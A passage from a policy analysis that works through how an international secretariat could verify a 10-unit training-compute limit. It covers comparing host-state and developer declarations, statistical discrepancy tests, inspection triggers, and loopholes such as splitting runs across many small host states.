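Finally, everyone has to count operations the same way, and published rules differ. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines for AI developers count all operations equally, whatever the number format. Under the draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, an operation on 32-bit numbers would presumably count as two.

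Calculations that chips repeat to save memory could cause a larger difference, since including them can raise the count by a third. The European Commission lets developers leave them out. If C left them out and the developer included them, C's 2.1 units would be 2.8 by the developer's method, close to the 2.9 the developer reported. The secretariat should therefore check the counting method before it suspects anything is missing.

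A developer might also try to divide one run into two. It could stop at 9 units, register the model as finished, and then start a "new" run of 2 units from it. Under the Commission's guidelines, the earlier training counts towards the new model's total, which would be 11 units. But the guidelines leave out the compute used to train a parent model for distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. A developer could use 9 units to train the parent and 9 to train its successor without either total reaching 10.

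### Which gaps to query

The secretariat can now compare the figures for each site:

| Site | Host state's figure | Developer's figure | Gap | Combined standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0 | 0.48 | 0 |
| B | 3.6 | 3.5 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.2 |
| C | 2.1 | 2.9 | 0.8 | 0.29 | 2.8 |
| Total | 9.9 | 10.6 | 0.7 | 0.68 | 1.0 |

If the secretariat applied the test that nuclear plants use for shipments, with a limit of two combined standard errors, it would query C's gap and ignore B's. It needs the figures for each site, because the totals differ by only one combined standard error and a secretariat with just the developer's total would find nothing to query.

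A fixed discrepancy threshold would work badly here. If the secretariat followed the OPCW and used one quantity, say 1 unit, as both its declaration and discrepancy thresholds, it would ignore C's 0.8-unit gap and accept a total of 9.9, even though that gap determines whether the run is within the limit. A much lower fixed threshold would flag honest differences. If it were 0.01 units, the draft agreement's reporting threshold, two honest estimates of A's share would differ by more than that about 98% of the time.

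The statistical test allows larger gaps for larger shares. For A, the secretariat would ignore any gap below about 0.95 units, almost a tenth of the limit.

A second test would help with runs near the limit. The secretariat could take the higher of the two figures for each site and check whether this pushes the total over the limit. In the example, the higher figures are 4.2, 3.6 and 2.9, which add up to 10.7, so the secretariat would ask about C under this test too. If the developer had reported only 2.6 units for C, the gap would be 1.9 combined standard errors and would pass the statistical test. But the higher figures would total 10.4, so the secretariat would still send a query.

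The second test would also prompt many queries about lawful runs, because taking the higher of two uncertain figures pushes the total up. For an honestly declared run of 9.5 units, the total of the higher figures would exceed 10 about four times in ten. This seems acceptable, because sending a letter takes little effort. The secretariat would rarely need to write about runs far below the limit.

The chance of a false alarm also rises with the number of sites. With a limit of two standard errors, about one in eight honestly declared runs would have at least one false alarm if they used three sites, and about 60% would if they used 20. Raising the limit to three standard errors would cut the figure for 20 sites to about 5%, but C's gap of 2.8 standard errors would then pass.

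### What C finds

C's officials recheck their records. The developer rented chips in C from three companies, which performed 2.1, 0.4 and 0.2 units. C requires reports only from companies that perform at least 0.5 units, so it received only the first company's report. Per-company cut-offs cause the same error in chemical declarations. C collects the two missing reports and amends its figure to 2.7.

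The host states' total is now 10.5 units. The remaining gap with the developer's figure is 0.2 units, less than one combined standard error, so the secretariat closes the query.

The secretariat was fairly lucky to find this mistake. C had left out 0.6 units, and random errors widened the gap to 0.8. With the same omission and different random errors, C would pass the statistical test about four times in ten. If A had left out 0.6 units from its larger share, the secretariat would have had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting the omission with that test.

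The run now looks as if it broke the limit, but the figures do not prove it. If the three states' errors are independent, the standard error of the total is:

√(0.336² + 0.288² + 0.216²) = 0.49 units

The errors may not be independent. If all three states relied on the same wrong figure for the chips' speed, for example, their declarations would all be too high or all be too low. With fully shared errors, the standard error is 8% of the total, or 0.84 units. The total is 0.5 units over the limit, which is 1.0 standard error if the errors are independent and 0.6 if they are fully shared, both below two.

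The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, which brings together international measurement organisations, has a formula for this situation. According to JCGM (2012), if errors follow a bell curve and there is little other information about the quantity, the probability that it is within an upper limit is:

Φ((limit − estimate) ÷ standard error)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For the amended total, the probability that the run was lawful is 15% if the errors are independent and 28% if they are shared. For the original total of 9.9, it was only 58% even with independent errors. A declared total just below the limit is therefore weak evidence of compliance, even if nobody has left anything out.

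Averaging the host states' total with the developer's would help a little. The average is 10.55 units, with a standard error of 0.35 if all six errors are independent, which lowers the probability that the run was lawful to about 6%. More precise measurements would help more. A total of 10.5 would be two standard errors above the limit if the host states reduced the error on each figure from 8% to about 4%, or to 2.4% if their errors are shared.

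### When to send inspectors

The inspection trigger could depend on the declared total, on a bound that allows for error, or on how a state answers a query. The table compares three triggers that use the total. It gives the chance of an inspection for three true totals, assuming that everyone declares honestly, errors are independent and each host state's proportion of the total stays the same. The upper and lower bounds are two standard errors above and below the declared total.

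| Trigger | Declared total needed | True total 9.5 (lawful) | True total 10.5 (5% over) | True total 12 (20% over) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound exceeds the limit | 9.14 | 79% | 99.7% | Almost 100% |
| Declared total exceeds the limit | 10 | 13% | 85% | Almost 100% |
| Lower bound exceeds the limit | 11.04 | Under 0.1% | 14% | 96% |

With the example's total of 10.5, inspectors would go in under the first two triggers but not the third.

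The choice involves the same trade-off as any measured limit, because moving the cut-off reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. JCGM notes that a decision based on a measurement very close to a limit can be wrong half the time. One industrial standard it describes accepts a product only if the measurement is at least two standard errors inside the specification, which keeps the chance of accepting a bad one to 2.3% or less. The upper-bound trigger works the same way.

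If training runs were treated with the same caution, inspectors would visit nearly four in five lawful runs of 9.5 units. A developer that wanted to keep its chance of an inspection near 2% would have to plan for about 8.4 units, so the practical limit would be well below the agreed one.

The lower-bound trigger would almost never inconvenience a lawful developer, but inspectors would miss 86% of runs that were 5% over. The trigger would also reward bad record-keeping, because if each state's standard error rose from 8% to 15%, the declared total would have to reach 12.1 units before anyone could inspect.

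A trigger based on an unanswered query has different problems. C replied, so it would not face an inspection. Some false alarms would come from slow ministries, which also send the OPCW late declarations. A state that replied promptly with a convincing lie would avoid inspection. The trigger also does not depend on the total, and in the example no query is still open, although the run is probably over the limit.

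An inspection provides better information, so it should require less certainty than a formal finding of a violation. The declared total seems the best main trigger for an inspection, with a missing or inadequate reply as a second. The secretariat could keep the lower bound for formal findings. About one in eight lawful runs of 9.5 units would then lead to an inspection, compared with fewer than one in 100 runs of 9 units.

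A declared total is a fair trigger only if the measurements are reasonably good. In one of JCGM's examples, inspectors judge an instrument by its measured error alone, but only if two standard errors are at most a third of the permitted error. A compute agreement could similarly require two standard errors to be below, say, 5% of the total. For the three-state run, the figure is 9.4%, so the host states would have to improve their measurements.

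None of these triggers would catch a host state and a developer that colluded.

Negotiators would also have to decide who can order an inspection. Under the draft agreement, a challenge inspection requires consensus on an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China. If A were the United States, it could block an inspection of its own data centres. Once the Council calls for an inspection, the state must give access within 24 hours. The draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. With the upper-bound trigger, about 25 lawful runs of 9.5 units would use up that quota. Inspections based on totals would probably need a separate right of access that did not depend on the Council's vote.

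### What inspectors would check

Inspectors would first check how many hours the chips worked. If C's chips were Nvidia H100s running at 40% utilisation, its 2.7 units took about 1.9 million chip-hours, including 0.4 million at the two companies C had left out. Inspectors could count the chips and compare the hours with invoices and electricity records. Baker and colleagues suggest putting meters on the power supply to each server, with cameras and tamper-evident packaging. Inspectors would also look for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators.

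They would then check how many operations the chips performed per hour. Baker and colleagues propose rerunning parts of the declared work while software or counters on the chips record the operations. Scher and Thiergart would do this in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the developer's secrets, which they admit is hard to arrange. Of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU*, seven include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections, but only three include rerunning declared work.

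The third check is whether the work was assigned to the right run. A data centre could reduce its declared share by recording some of the hours under another identifier or as ordinary work for customers, so inspectors would also need to sample work recorded in those ways.

Although C made the mistake, inspectors would reduce the uncertainty in the total more by visiting A and B. C's figure contributes only 19% of the variance (the squared standard error) of the total, compared with 47% for A and 34% for B. Cutting the error at C to 2% would lower the standard error of the total only from 0.49 to 0.45 units, while doing the same at both A and B instead would lower it to 0.24. A total of 10.5 would then be just over two standard errors above the limit, assuming the estimates themselves did not change. Inspectors would still have a good reason to visit C, to find out whether any other companies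 are missing from its declaration.

If the result were still unclear, Baker and colleagues suggest that the secretariat could let more people examine the developer's declarations directly. Examining the developer's code would be a last resort, because this would expose secrets. In extreme cases, the secretariat could demand that the developer switch off some or all of its computing during the investigation. Baker and colleagues also consider partial penalties, to deter a developer from committing several ambiguous violations in the hope that nobody can prove any of them.

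That strategy would become riskier with each run. If a developer's declared totals averaged 10.5 units over four runs, the average would be two standard errors above the limit, provided the errors were independent from run to run. Averaging would not reduce a bias that affected every run equally.

### Year ends, double counts and outsiders

Suppose the run starts in November and ends in February. A, B and C perform 2.4, 2.0 and 1.5 units by 31 December, and another 1.8, 1.6 and 1.2 in the new year. If states declared compute by calendar year, the totals would be 5.9 and 4.6 units, both far below the limit. Unlike a chemical shipment that crosses the year end, the run would not even produce a mismatch if the developer also reported by calendar year.

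The secretariat should therefore add up figures by run identifier, not by year. Developers can still calculate each period separately and then add up the results, as the European Commission tells them to do when the number of chips changes during a run. The secretariat could also use the year-end figures as a warning that the run had already used 59% of its allowance. More frequent reports would give earlier warnings, but Baker and colleagues estimate that the cost of verification rises roughly in proportion to how often states report.

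A double count creates the opposite problem. Suppose a company from A owns a data centre in B that performed 1 unit of the run, and A includes that unit by mistake. A then declares 5.2 units instead of 4.2, and the host states' total rises from 10.5 to 11.5, which is 2.7 standard errors above the limit. A clerical mistake now looks like proof of a violation. The statistical test would not reveal the error, because the gap between A's figure and the developer's is only 1.9 combined standard errors.

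If every declaration named the data centres it covered, the secretariat could see that the same one appeared under both A and B, and would not need statistics to find the double count.

The case is harder if C is outside the agreement. The secretariat then has declarations for the 7.8 units in A and B, but only the developer's own figure of 2.9 units for C. Accepting that figure gives a total of 10.7, which the secretariat cannot check against a declaration from C. It could instead calculate the most computing the chips in C could have done. If the developer's figure assumes 40% utilisation, the same chip-hours at full speed would give 7.25 units, for a total of about 15. Using this maximum would make almost any developer with a large site in C appear to break the limit, while accepting the developer's figure would make C an attractive place to hide computing.

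The best solution is probably to make the developer's own government responsible. It could forbid its companies to train in a state outside the agreement unless that state confirms the amount of computing and admits inspectors. The IAEA's model agreement places a similar responsibility on states that export nuclear material to countries that will not place it under safeguards. The draft agreement goes much further and would deny outsiders the use of AI chips whose unsupervised use could lead to superintelligence. If both the host state and the developer were outside the agreement, the secretariat would have no declaration, and intelligence agencies would have to find the run.

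### Why the reporting threshold must apply to the run

Now suppose the developer divides the work among 12 host states, with 0.9 units in each. The total is 10.8 units, which is over the limit. If each state has to declare only shares above 1 unit, none of them declares anything.

Kryś and colleagues call a similar tactic "compute structuring", in which a developer avoids oversight by splitting a run into smaller workloads at several cloud companies. Splitting a run does not require huge sites, and Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of around 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together. At 40% utilisation, 5,000 H100s would complete a 0.9-unit share in a little over five days.

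A lower national threshold would reduce the problem without removing it. If n host states each fall below a threshold of t units, together they can leave out almost n × t units. With a threshold of 0.1 units, 12 small hosts could leave out almost 1.2 units. If the whole run took 11 units, the larger hosts would declare about 9.8, and the run would seem lawful. The developer chooses how many host states to use, so negotiators cannot choose t without guessing n.

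The threshold should therefore apply to the run. For example, the rule could require every host state to declare its share, however small, of any run that will exceed 0.1 units in total. In the 12-state example, the secretariat would receive 12 declarations of 0.9 units and could add them up. The OPCW's members applied similar reasoning when they agreed to compare the declaration threshold with a country's total trade in a chemical rather than with each company's trade.

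States would have to give actual figures for small shares. In chemical declarations they may write "<30", which is good enough for comparing two reports, but from 12 entries of "<1" the secretariat could conclude only that the total was below 12 units.

A host state cannot tell from the size of a share, whether 0.9 units or 0.02, if it belongs to a large run, so the rule depends on the run identifier. The developer would have to register the run before starting it, and data centres would have to ask customers for the identifier before training could begin. A developer that never registered could still tell each data centre that its share was a separate small run.

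Negotiators could make this harder by adding a hardware threshold, but it would have to be low. The American executive order of 2023, since revoked, applied reporting requirements to cloud companies with clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second and fast enough networks, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes. At 40% utilisation, a cluster just below that speed could finish a 10-unit run in three days. The draft agreement would instead require states to register any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. At the same utilisation, 16 H100s would perform about 0.05 units in 90 days, so a developer would need about 200 such clusters to finish a 10-unit run in that time.

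### How the example compares with published rules

Published work covers parts of this procedure, but usually for a different purpose. The European Commission's guidelines come closest to setting a tolerance for compute figures. They let developers use any estimation method if, in the developers' best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30%. Developers must also document their assumptions and the uncertainty, and it would be useful to require the same of host states.

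A margin of 30% would be too wide for enforcing a limit. If it represented two standard errors, the standard error of each figure would be 15%. C's 0.8-unit gap would then be only 1.5 combined standard errors, so the secretariat would not query it under the statistical test. With a declared total of 9.9 units, the true total could be anywhere from 6.9 to 12.9. The margin is easier to defend in European law, where crossing 10^25 operations brings extra duties but does not make the training illegal. The Commission also recognises that developers sometimes have to make estimates before training is complete.

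The thresholds in the draft agreement already apply to whole runs, rightly, and would prohibit the example run. The draft also requires reports before training starts, which is better than calculating a total after the developer has already trained the model. But the report contains an estimate, and the draft's article on training does not specify how far the actual figure may differ from it.

One method from nuclear practice is to derive the discrepancy threshold from measurement uncertainty, but the IAEA's handbook leaves the numbers to national authorities. For training compute, the host states should agree on a common method, because a state that set its own threshold would be deciding how large an error in its own declaration the secretariat had to ignore.
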